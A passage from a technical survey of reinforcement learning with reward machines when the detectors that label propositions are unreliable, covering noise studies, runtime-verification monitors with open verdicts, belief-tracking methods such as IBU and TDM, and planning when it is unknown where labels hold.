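A designer could add a transition back to *start* for when *key* becomes false, much as the DoorKey machine written by GPT-4o takes back its reward if the agent drops the key. A false positive would then last only until the next correct label, but a false negative would now cancel real progress until the next correct one. This repair only works for lasting conditions, not for ones such as "the agent has visited room A". It also changes the task slightly, since the original formula doesn't require the agent to keep the key until the door opens.

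### What random errors did to trained agents

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of wrong labels in two small grid worlds. In each world, they trained ten agents with correct labels and a hand-made reward machine until every agent always succeeded. They then tested the agents with noisy labels. At each step, with a fixed probability, they removed one randomly chosen proposition from the label set or replaced it with another.

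In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, then has to find the cookie and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the agent sees a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, and must fetch the matching symbol from the correct room.

| Labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
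| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

These losses are much smaller than the calculation for *key* would suggest. With 10 per cent noise, a successful CookieWorld episode took about 37 steps. At that length, 98 per cent of episodes would contain at least one altered label, but only 16 per cent failed. Most wrong labels did no lasting harm, presumably because the machine had no transition for them in its current state. In the running example, a false *door* has no effect in *start*. The 63 per cent figure therefore applies only to a proposition that triggers a transition from the machine's current state.

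All the failures in SymbolWorld came from fetching the wrong symbol. If the noise swaps one symbol for another when the agent first sees its instruction, the machine moves to the state for the wrong task. The agent then fails even if every later label is correct. Random noise rarely affects that step, but an attacker could target it.

### Errors on goals and on prohibitions

The effect of an error also depends on whether the formula requires the proposition or forbids it.

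| Role in the formula | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (*key*, *door*) | awards progress that the agent has not made | loses progress that the agent has made |
| Prohibition (*lava*) | ends a good episode | hides a violation |

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of unearned progress in which a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. A false positive for gold can send the robot to the depot with a worthless mineral, and it can't try again because arriving there ends the episode.

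A falsely detected goal can advance the machine only in states where that goal comes next, but a prohibition usually applies throughout the task. A false *lava* label fails the task from either *start* or *has key*. Suppose an agent touches lava in 5 per cent of its 100-step episodes, and the detector catches every contact but has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per step. About 65 per cent of episodes will end in *failed*, and in more than nine in ten of those the agent will never have touched lava.

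Missed violations are harder to notice because the automaton doesn't change state. In the driving task with the forward-facing camera, Li and colleagues tested an agent whose labels recorded only the more likely answer. When the agent reversed through the junction, the light was more likely not to be red, so the label was always "no violation". The trained agent often reversed through the junction whether or not the light was red, because it was faster.

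A detector's threshold should therefore depend on the formula, and may have to be low for *lava* but high for a goal. The same proposition can be a goal in one task and a prohibition in another, as when a robot must open a door in the first and leave it shut in the second. An engineer who reuses a detector across reward machines would do better to keep its confidence scores and set the threshold separately for each task.

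### Requiring several positive readings

A common way to reduce false advances is to accept a proposition only after several positive readings in a row. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, a given run of three readings has a 0.01³ chance, or one in a million, of being all false positives. A search of 100 steps contains 98 such runs, so requiring three positive readings in a row reduces the chance of a false advance from 63 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

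The filter delays every real transition by at least two steps and adds false negatives. If the detector misses a held key 10 per cent of the time, the first three readings are all positive only 73 per cent of the time. Accepting two positive readings out of three raises the chance of detecting the key in those readings to 97 per cent, but the chance of a false advance over 100 steps is then about 2 per cent. Both rules are poor choices for *lava* because a contact that lasts only one step would never count.

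These figures hold only if the errors are independent, but successive camera images are often nearly identical. If a closed gripper beside the key looks like a gripper holding it, the next two images will probably look the same. Suppose the detector is still wrong on 1 per cent of steps, but its errors come in runs of ten steps. A new run then starts about once every thousand steps, and the chance of a false advance over 100 steps is between 9 and 10 per cent, with or without the filter. That is lower than 63 per cent, but almost a thousand times higher than the filter's designer would have calculated by assuming independent errors.

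Repeated readings help more if something changes between them, such as the camera angle or the type of sensor. Lifting the gripper before the second reading would distinguish a held key from one on the table. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the mining robot: digging again in the same cell gives the same mineral and so provides no new evidence.

### Verdicts that can stay open

A filter still has to return true or false at every step. Researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against formal specifications, have developed monitors with a third answer. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts on the part of a trace seen so far:

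- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the formula
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

One example is the rule that something bad must not happen before a program calls its *init* function. The verdict is false if the bad event comes first and true if *init* comes first. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive, and a monitor limited to true and false would have to give a misleading verdict.

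In the running example, *failed* corresponds to false, *done* to true, and the other two states to inconclusive. This assumes that the ban on lava ends when the door opens. If the ban lasts forever, the verdict can become false but never true. Some formulas, such as "return to base again and again", never get a true or false verdict, because any finite trace could continue in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it.

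In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that a verdict of true or false never changes as more observations arrive. This is useful when the labels are correct, because monitoring can stop once there is a verdict, but with an unreliable detector it makes a single error permanent. One false detection of *init* would make the verdict true, and a later bad event would not change it.

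The inconclusive verdict of Bauer and colleagues covers events that have not happened yet, but not events that may have happened unseen. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, note that standard monitors treat a missing proposition as false. In their example, a simulated rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility and may abandon its mission only if it detects gamma radiation. In one trace it detects gamma radiation and turns back, but the label is missing because the monitor can't tell gamma from alpha or beta radiation. A standard monitor then reports a violation that never occurred. It also confirms that the rover found an undamaged barrel and moved on to the next, although both barrels had cuts that the monitor couldn't distinguish from rust.

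Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two symbols, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither is present, the proposition is unknown. Their monitor can return six verdicts, including one for a formula that can never be settled. They prove that a verdict of true or false on the incomplete trace also holds for the complete one.

The proof assumes that the labels the monitor receives are correct. An engineer could mark a label as unknown whenever the detector's confidence is between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, but the monitor would still receive wrong labels when the detector is mistaken and its confidence is outside that range.

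### A trace that nobody can settle

Suppose smoke blocks the camera at step 3 of the running example, just as the agent passes the lava. The monitor can keep a list of every task state that fits what it has received.

| Step | Labels received | Possible task states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing is true | *start* | open |
| 2 | *key* | *has key* | open |
| 3 | *key*; *lava* unknown | *has key* or *failed* | open |
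| 4 | *key* | *has key* or *failed* | open |
| 5 | *key* and *door* | *done* or *failed* | open |

The agent has opened the door, but the verdict depends on the unknown label at step 3. Later labels can't settle it, because the machine can't leave either *done* or *failed* once it gets there. Bollig calls the beginning of such a trace an "ugly prefix". Counting the unknown label as false, as Pix2Pred does, would give the agent a reward it may not deserve, and counting it as true might penalize an episode in which the agent did nothing wrong.

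Other unknown labels cause only temporary uncertainty about the automaton's state. If *key* is unknown at step 2 and true at step 3, the automaton could be in *start* or *has key* after step 2, but must be in *has key* after step 3.

Late-arriving data or knowledge of the environment may also make up for a missing observation. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) defines verdicts for traces whose missing parts may arrive later, such as the recording from a second camera. In one of Bollig's examples, the monitor can't observe an error, but the error always leads to a visible signal. If touching lava always set off a heat alarm one step later, a working alarm that stayed silent at step 4 would rule out lava contact at step 3 and settle the verdict.

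### Estimating what happened in a gap

When a gap can't be closed, a monitor can still estimate how likely it is that the formula holds. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for programs that record only some of their events to save computing time. It uses a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of moving between unobserved system states and the probability of each event in each state. The algorithm tracks the joint probability of the system's state and the monitor's state. An observed event moves the monitor as usual. At a gap, the algorithm weights every event that could have occurred by its probability.

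In one example, a Mars rover passes a command to an instrument. The next event is a result with probability 0.93, and 97 per cent of results are successes. If the monitor misses that event, it was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90 and a failure with probability 0.03. In the remaining 7 per cent of cases, the instrument reported no result.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on simulated rover logs with an average of 587 events, after replacing 47 per cent of the events with gaps. They grouped the logs by predicted probability and compared each prediction with the share of logs that satisfied the specification. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The test favoured the method because the algorithm was given the position and length of each gap and the command the missing event belonged to. They say it is generally unrealistic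 to assume that the command is known.

The estimates also depend on the model, which was learned from complete logs. An agent in training keeps changing its behaviour, so a model learned from its early episodes may soon be out of date. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) allows for some of this uncertainty by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. If the 0.93 in the rover example could be anything from 0.85 to 0.97, the chance of a hidden success would lie between 0.82 and 0.94.

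The longer a gap in observations lasts, the harder it is to estimate what was missed. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, imagine a rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While it drives itself, 90 per cent of messages are routine pings and the rest change its speed or stop it. A single missing message was probably a ping, but if ten in a row go missing, the chance that all were pings is only 35 per cent. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the rover could ask others nearby what they received.

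These methods suit detectors that can report "unknown", since the monitor needs the gaps to be marked, but they don't correct false labels. In Stoller and colleagues' algorithm, the monitor treats every observed event as certain, so a false *key* would still move it to *has key*. To allow for false labels, a monitor has to treat the task state as uncertain after every label, as the belief in *Neural Reward Machines* does.

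## Tracking a belief about task progress

An agent with an unreliable detector has to act even when it isn't sure which task state it is in. Li and colleagues described this problem in a 2022 workshop paper and developed it into a general framework in 2024. Rewards depend on the labels that L* assigns, but the agent never receives those labels. Instead, it has an abstraction model, which is any program that estimates something useful about the task from the agent's history. The model can be a trained classifier, a sensor or a vision-language model, and its estimates may be wrong.

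### The task state as a hidden variable

A partially observable decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and four functions:

- μ(s), the probability that an episode starts in state s
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to s′
- ω(o | s), the probability that the agent observes o when the state is s
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for the step.

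The agent receives an observation oₜ but not the state sₜ. Different states may produce the same observation, so the best action can depend on the whole history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Li and colleagues prove that acting under uncertain labels is equivalent to solving a process of this kind whose hidden state is the pair (s, u). The environment moves as usual, the reward machine moves according to L*, and the agent observes only o. Equivalent here means that every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that acts identically after the same history and earns the same expected return.

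The abstraction model does not appear in this process. Li and colleagues also prove that swapping one abstraction model for another does not change the optimal behaviour. The model computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so it adds no information. An ideal learner could therefore ignore a bad model, but real learners struggle to extract everything they need from raw histories, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

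Another theorem shows that an agent that observes the full state loses nothing by not seeing the labels from L*, because L* is a fixed function of (s, a, s′) and the agent knows all three. With enough training, the mining robot could learn where to dig from the rewards alone, because the gold is in the same cells every time.

If part of the environment is hidden, labels may give the agent information that it can't get any other way. Li and colleagues give an example in which the world is in one of two equally likely states and stays there for the whole episode. Every observation looks the same. One action earns 1 in the first state, and the other earns 1 in the second. An agent without labels can only guess, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. If a proposition is true in just one of the states, an agent that sees the proposition's label after the first step can earn 1 on every later step.

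### A hard guess, a running belief and a direct prediction

Li and colleagues divide the agent into a part that estimates the task state and a part that decides what to do. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The abstraction model M takes the history hₜ and returns an output.
2. An inference module turns the outputs so far into a belief ũₜ, which gives each task state a probability.
3. The policy π(a | hₜ, ũₜ) chooses an action.
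4. The environment returns the true reward and the next observation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.

They compare three inference modules. The simplest, Naive, uses an abstraction model that outputs a single label set, and treats this label set as correct:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ))

This is the ordinary update of a reward machine with L̂ in place of L*. It cannot represent uncertainty, so detecting gold with 51 per cent confidence has the same effect as detecting it with 99 per cent confidence.

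Independent belief updating, or IBU, uses an abstraction model that gives a probability M(hₜ)[σ] for every label set σ:

ũₜ[u] = Σ_σ Σ_u′ 1[δᵤ(u′, σ) = u] · ũₜ₋₁[u′] · M(hₜ)[σ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if label set σ takes the machine from u′ to u, and 0 otherwise. For each pair of earlier task state and label set, IBU finds the state the machine would move to and adds the product of the pair's two probabilities to that state's probability. *Neural Reward Machines* updates its belief in essentially the same way, as do Parac and colleagues in their work on learning the automaton.

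In temporal dependency modelling (TDM), the abstraction model M predicts the task state directly from the history, ũₜ = M(hₜ), without first estimating the propositions. One way to build such a model is to train a recurrent network on recorded histories for which the true task state is known.

### Digging twice in the same cell

Suppose the mining robot digs in a cell that its abstraction model gives a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig, IBU correctly puts the chance that the robot has gold at 0.3. If the robot digs there again, IBU multiplies the 0.7 chance of no gold by 0.7, which leaves 0.49. After k digs, IBU puts the chance that the robot has gold at 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

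| Digs in the cell | IBU's belief in having gold | Belief that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The extra digs add no evidence, since they all give the same mineral. In Li and colleagues' grid, the cell in fact contains pyrite, so the robot could dig there forever without success.

On a small grid, the robot can avoid this problem by updating its belief only the first time it digs in each cell, as some planning methods for unknown label maps do. Digging in a different cell still provides new evidence. If the robot digs once in the 0.3 cell and once in a cell with a 0.6 chance of gold, and the two estimates are independent, its chance of having gold is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. But the 0.6 cell contains pyrite too, and counting each cell only once doesn't correct the abstraction model's wrong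 estimates.

Camera images are harder than grid cells because no two images are exactly the same, so the agent can't skip the ones it has seen before. It would have to identify which images are similar enough to produce the same mistake.

Roboticists knew about this problem long before it came up for reward machines. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, explain why a detector's outputs are correlated. The outputs would be independent if the robot knew both whether the object was there and everything about its surroundings that affects the image. But the robot doesn't know the surroundings, and they affect every image it takes from the same place. If neither the robot nor the scene moves, Velez and colleagues expect no new information after a handful of images.

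One robot searched buildings for doors and signs. It learned how strongly its detector's outputs at different positions depended on one another, and used this to judge whether a detour to another viewpoint was worth the extra travel. This method detected objects significantly better than the tested alternatives, in simulation and on a real robot.

Current vision-language models also repeat their mistakes. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to click on a described target in a screenshot, and tested whether disagreement between two answers revealed errors. Comparing GPT-6.1's answer with a second answer from the same model caught 17 per cent of its misses. Comparing it with an answer from a different, cheaper model caught 61 per cent, but also flagged more clicks overall. Asking one model the same question at ten successive steps therefore gives much less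 evidence than ten independent answers would.

### Evidence that arrives late

Li and colleagues show that IBU can go wrong even with the best possible abstraction model, so a better detector may not remove correlated errors. They call an inference module consistent if there is some abstraction model with which it returns the correct belief, Pr(uₜ | hₜ), after every possible history.

All three modules are consistent when the agent observes the full state, because the ideal abstraction model then reproduces L* exactly or, for TDM, the true task state. Under partial observability, only TDM is consistent. Naive fails because it always puts all its probability on one task state, so no abstraction model allows it to represent a correct belief of 50 per cent for each of two states.

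IBU fails because it can't reverse its earlier updates. Suppose the agent in the running example crosses a patch of ground without seeing it, and the patch has a 50 per cent chance of being lava. The correct probability of *failed* is now 0.5. One step later the agent turns round and sees that the patch is bare stone, so the correct probability drops to 0. IBU still gives *failed* at least 0.5, whatever the abstraction model outputs, because the machine has no transition out of *failed*. IBU can use the new image only to label the current step, not to correct the earlier label.

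TDM passes the test almost by definition, because the correct belief is a function of the history and the ideal abstraction model is that function. This doesn't show whether a real network will come close to it. In 2022, Li and colleagues proved a related result for their first version of TDM, then called Reward Machine State Modelling, in which the network and the policy train together. The network's belief is correct and the policy is optimal if every possible history occurs during training and both parts reach their global optimum. Training is unlikely to meet either condition in practice.

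### What the trained agents did

Li and colleagues first tested how much error each method can tolerate, using a mining task with an adjustable abstraction model. In one version, the model's estimates were off by a similar amount in every cell. In the other, the model wrongly gave one worthless cell a chance of containing gold. A hard guess worked well while the errors were small, but failed once the estimate for any cell was on the wrong side of the 50 per cent threshold. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the agent kept digging in the same cell. A version of IBU that counted each cell only once was much more robust.

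The 2024 experiments used a similar mining task and three harder environments, with eight training runs for each method. In Traffic Light, the driving task described earlier, the agent has to fetch a package and bring it home. In Kitchen, the cleaning task described earlier, there are three chores, and each has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to read the name of one of 18 colours, touch only the pillar of that colour, and then enter a portal.

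For each of the three harder environments, Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour and labelled every step with the true propositions and task state. They trained the abstraction models for all three methods on equivalent data. In the mining task, where the probabilities were set by hand, TDM was IBU with the rule of counting each cell once.

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
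|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs up pyrite nearby and heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

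TDM learned about as quickly as an agent with access to L* and reached similar final rewards. A recurrent policy without the reward machine made little progress in any of the four environments. That comparison probably overstates the value of the machine's structure, since the recurrent policy also lacked the 2,000 labelled episodes.

The Kitchen agent with IBU made the same mistake as the robot that digs twice. From the foyer, the abstraction model correctly gives each chore a one-in-three chance of being done. IBU treats each step as another independent chance, so after t steps its belief that a given chore has been done at some point is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98 per cent for each chore and about 95 per cent for all three. The correct figure for all three is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent, however long the agent waits.

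Naive succeeded in the same environment because of a lucky error. Each chore is more likely to need doing than not, so Naive's hard guess is always "not done". This guess is wrong for a third of chores, but it sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. If two thirds of the chores had started out done, the hard guess would have been "done", and the agent might have stayed outside.

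In Traffic Light the results were reversed. The light is red about 36 per cent of the time, so Naive's guess of "no violation" is wrong for roughly a third of the crossings the agent makes in reverse. IBU records a 36 per cent chance of a violation, and its agent learned to wait for green. The independence assumption probably does little harm here, because the light's colour at one crossing has little to do with its colour at a much later one.

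These failures occurred even though all the agents trained on true rewards. The agent that reversed through red lights received the penalty only when it got home, many steps later. Under Naive, its estimated task state was the same whether or not it had run a red light, so the penalty would have appeared random. An ideal learner would have used the history to trace the penalty to the red light. Li and colleagues rule out a shortage of data, since in Traffic Light and Kitchen they kept training the abstraction models on the agent's current behaviour.

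In Colour Matching, only TDM estimated the task state accurately on recorded episodes of random behaviour, but the other agents still learned the task. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the detectors are least certain when the car is at the threshold distance for touching a pillar, and a trained agent can drive closer to remove the uncertainty.

### What TDM costs

TDM's abstraction model works for only one reward machine. If the designer changes the task from "the key, then the door" to "the door, then the key", the model's outputs refer to task states that no longer exist, so the new task requires training a new model. Naive and IBU can keep the same detectors.

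This also determines which methods can use an existing model without further training. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o in Traffic Light by showing it a picture of the grid and asking for the colour of the agent's cell. Naive and IBU estimated the task state nearly as accurately with its answers as with those of a classifier trained on the labelled episodes. They tested this on 100 recorded episodes and did not train an agent with it. GPT-4o could not replace TDM's network in the same way, because one picture doesn't show what happened earlier.

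Labelled data can take a lot of work to produce. The 2,000 episodes came to about 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. The simulator supplied the labels, but a person labelling one step per second would need about 128 eight-hour days to label the task states in Colour Matching. Li and colleagues also warn that some of the machine's transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn. A robot that moves at random will hardly ever fetch a key and then open a door, so its recordings would contain few examples of *done*.

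The other main limitation is the assumption of true rewards during training. Li and colleagues suggest removing it in future work.

### A belief that uses what is physically possible

In November 2026, Parac and Ardon removed it by calculating the reward from the belief itself. At each step, their agent receives the change in the total reward it expects to have earned so far. If the only reward is 1 for reaching *done*, and the belief in *done* rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent receives 0.5. If the belief then falls to 0.3, it loses 0.4. With this method, any error in the belief also causes an error in the reward.

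They also changed how the agent computes the belief. For every detector, they measured the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate on a small set of labelled episodes. They combined these with a prior P(L | u), which says how likely each true label set L is in task state u. If the detectors report L̃, the weight for moving from u to u′ is

C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ_L P(L | u) · 1[δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

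The new belief in u′ is the sum of ũₜ₋₁[u] · C[u, u′, L̃] over all u, divided by the total for all task states so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because of this division, a report that is unlikely in some task state lowers that state's probability, which IBU cannot do.

Suppose the belief is 0.5 for *start* and 0.5 for *has key*, and ignore the other states. An agent in *has key* always holds the key, and an agent in *start* picks it up on 2 per cent of steps. The detector has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and it now reports no key.

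| From | To | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | *start* | 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.95 | 0.4655 |
| *start* | *has key* | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| *has key* | *has key* | 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.0500 |

The new belief in *has key* is 0.051 / 0.5165 ≈ 0.10. The missing key has removed most of the earlier belief, even though the machine has no transition back to *start*.

Parac and Ardon compared this structured belief with Naive and IBU on 12 tasks, using labels from the vision-language model Gemma 4. On the eight tasks that involved visiting or collecting objects, the labels were accurate and all methods did about equally well. The other four used a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The table shows their success rates, averaged over five training runs.

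| Task | Naive | IBU | Structured belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than a hard guess on any of these four tasks, so having a belief is not enough by itself. Two of the detectors were poor, with Gemma's labels right in 75 per cent of frames for "the drawer is open" and 59 per cent for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in only 36 per cent of frames, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate. The structured belief gives such detectors little weight. It also uses physical facts written into the reward machine, such as that the robot must unlock a drawer before opening it, so a false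 report of an open drawer can't complete the task while the drawer is locked.

The new method needs much less task-specific information than TDM does. An engineer can measure a detector's error rates once and reuse them with every reward machine that contains the proposition. The prior depends on the machine, but a language model wrote it correctly in 119 of 120 attempts. For policy training, however, Parac and Ardon used expert-written machines and priors.

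The update still treats the detector's errors at successive steps as independent. Suppose an agent using the same key detector is certainly in *start*, and its gripper is closed beside the key. If the detector mistakenly reports the key, the belief in *has key* rises to 0.27. If the next two images are nearly identical and produce the same mistake, the belief rises to 0.88 and then 0.99, although the second and third reports add almost no evidence.

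## Planning when it is unknown where propositions hold

An agent may know its task state exactly and still not know where to go next. A robot that has just entered an unfamiliar building to get a key knows it is in *start*, but it doesn't know which room contains the key, so it is missing part of the labelling function. Its belief is therefore about which labels hold where, and if the key stays in place, each observation of the building can make that belief more accurate.

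### Labels redrawn at every visit

*LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) presents an early model. It represents a building as a graph of places, where place v has proposition p with a known probability P(v, p). The robot learns which propositions are true at a place only when it arrives, and the model draws them again at every visit. This suits a proposition such as whether a parking space is free, as long as conditions change faster than the robot returns.

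The planner combines the place v with the label set Z that the robot finds there. If action a moves the robot from v to v′ with probability P(v′ | v, a), the chance of arriving at v′ and finding Z′ is

P(v′ | v, a) × ∏ P(v′, p) for p in Z′ × ∏ (1 − P(v′, p)) for p not in Z′

For example, if a room has *key* with probability 0.6 and *lava* with probability 0.1, a robot that enters it finds exactly {key} with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

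Adding the task state gives an ordinary decision problem. Let x(i) be the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula from combined state i. It is 1 where the robot has satisfied the formula and 0 where it no longer can. Everywhere else,

x(i) = max over actions a of Σⱼ P(j | i, a) · x(j)

A linear programme solves these equations for all states together, and the best action in each state is the one that reaches the maximum. For tasks that never end, x is 1 in any group of states where the robot can stay and keep satisfying the formula. In Ding and colleagues' example, a robot repeatedly collects surveillance jobs. It observes the required event on 80 per cent of its visits to one region, so it only has to keep going back.

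### Labels that stay put

Suppose the key is in room A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in room B, and nobody moves it. A planner that redraws labels at every step calculates that a robot waiting in A has a 99 per cent chance of finding the key within five steps. It therefore sends the robot to wait in A, and in 40 per cent of cases the robot waits forever. Li and colleagues' mining robot made the same mistake when it kept digging in one cell.

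Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, measured how much it helps to correct the map during a mission. They drew 500 maps of 6 × 6 cells from one initial belief, and the robot had to visit a pick-up point and then a delivery point. An earlier planner by Guo and Zavlanos, which assumes that labels appear and disappear, completed the task on 139 maps. When Taheri and Aksaray let that planner update its belief and replan, it succeeded on all 500, in 10.67 steps on average. Their own method also succeeded on all 500, in 9.75 steps on average.

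The method assigns a penalty of β to every step and β/(1 − γ) to violating the formula, where γ is the discount factor. Never finishing incurs the same total penalty as a violation, so any plan with some chance of success is better than either. The robot replans whenever a label differs from its belief.

Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot will complete the task under two conditions. It must identify the labels of its own and neighbouring cells without error, and some plan must always have a chance of success under its current belief. Each such plan either completes the task or reveals an unknown label, and there are only finitely many unknown labels. The first condition is demanding, and they met it in their drone experiments with printed tags that a camera can read easily.

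### Looking first or committing

Whether the agent should look before choosing a room depends on how many steps a wrong choice would add. Suppose it stands in a corridor, five steps from each room and with ten steps between the rooms. If it goes straight to A, it needs 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 steps on average to reach the key. If it first spends two steps looking into A from the corridor, and the look is always right, it needs 2 + 5 = 7.

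A real detector makes mistakes. Suppose it reports a key in A 90 per cent of the time when the key is there and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. A positive report raises the probability that the key is in A from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87, and a negative report lowers it to 0.06 / 0.38 ≈ 0.16. The agent goes to A after a positive report and to B after a negative one, so it now chooses the wrong room 14 per cent of the time.

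| Plan | Average steps, rooms 5 steps away | Average steps, rooms 2 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Look first, perfect detector | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Look first, imperfect detector | 8.4 | 4.6 |

When the rooms are two steps away, going to the wrong one first adds four steps, but this happens only 40 per cent of the time. It therefore adds 1.6 steps on average, which is less than the two steps needed to look. Looking also doesn't help if the result can't change the decision. If the detector reported a key 60 per cent of the time when it was there and 50 per cent when it wasn't, a negative report would lower the probability that the key is in A only to 0.55, so the agent would go to A either way.

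Whether to look first also depends on the formula. If the wrong room has lava just inside the door, committing to A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while looking first with the imperfect detector succeeds 86 per cent of the time. Looking would then be worth two extra steps at almost any distance.

### A planner that decides when to look

Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, built a planner that can choose to gather information during a temporal-logic task. The fullest description is in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). The agent starts with a prior probability ℓ for every proposition in every cell. Let T be the chance of a positive report if the proposition is true there, and F the chance if it is false. Both can depend on where the agent stands. The new probability is

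after a positive report: ℓT / (ℓT + (1 − ℓ)F)

after a negative report: ℓ(1 − T) / (ℓ(1 − T) + (1 − ℓ)(1 − F))

These formulas gave the 0.87 and 0.16 above. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Update every ℓ from the latest reports.
2. Measure how much the belief has changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the change is below a threshold, continue with the current plan.
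3. Otherwise, count each proposition as true where ℓ is at least 0.5 and false elsewhere, and compute the best plan for that map.
4. Draw random maps from the belief and average the plan's chance of success over them. The risk is the gap between this average and the chance of success on the most likely map.
5. If the risk is below a second threshold, follow the plan. If not, take a short detour to gather information and start again.

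In the two-room example, the most likely map has the key in A. A plan that visits only A succeeds with probability 1 under that map but with probability 0.6 under the belief, so the risk is 0.4. With a risk threshold of 0.2, the agent would look first, even if the rooms were only two steps away, because the test ignores the effort of looking.

The method also treats the labels of different cells as independent, so finding room A empty would not make a key in room B more likely. In this example, 24 per cent of the random maps would have a key in both rooms and another 24 per cent would have no key in either.

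Step 4 uses a random sample of maps because there are too many to check them all. With 64 cells and one uncertain proposition, there are 2⁶⁴ maps, or about 18 billion billion. The average over N random maps is wrong by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, 185 maps are therefore enough, whatever the size of the grid. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* reports a test in which the average settled after about 20 maps.

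To choose a detour, the agent searches short action sequences and favours those expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the propositions that can change its current task state. An agent that still needs the key therefore has no reason to inspect the door. The detour should also leave the task state unchanged and let the agent return to where it started. However, reducing uncertainty is not always useful. The poor detector above would reduce it slightly, so looking would be given some value even though the agent would go to A anyway.

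The table shows results for reaching a target while avoiding obstacles on a grid of 64 cells.

| Version | Success | Average steps | Plans computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief only | 0% | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| Latest report only, replan every step | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayesian update, replan every step | 84% | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| The same, with detours | 92% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Bayesian update, replan after large changes | 80% | 22.8 | 14.8 |
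| The same, with detours | 86% | 22.6 | 14.6 |

Accumulating evidence made by far the largest difference. The benefit of detours is less certain. The success rates are all even numbers, which suggests 50 runs per version, so the difference between 84 and 92 per cent would be only four runs. Replanning only after large changes reduced planning by about a third, but a few more runs failed.

### Learning a policy while the map changes

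*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same update for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent receives true rewards but starts without the reward machine or a model of its own movements, so it must also infer the machine.

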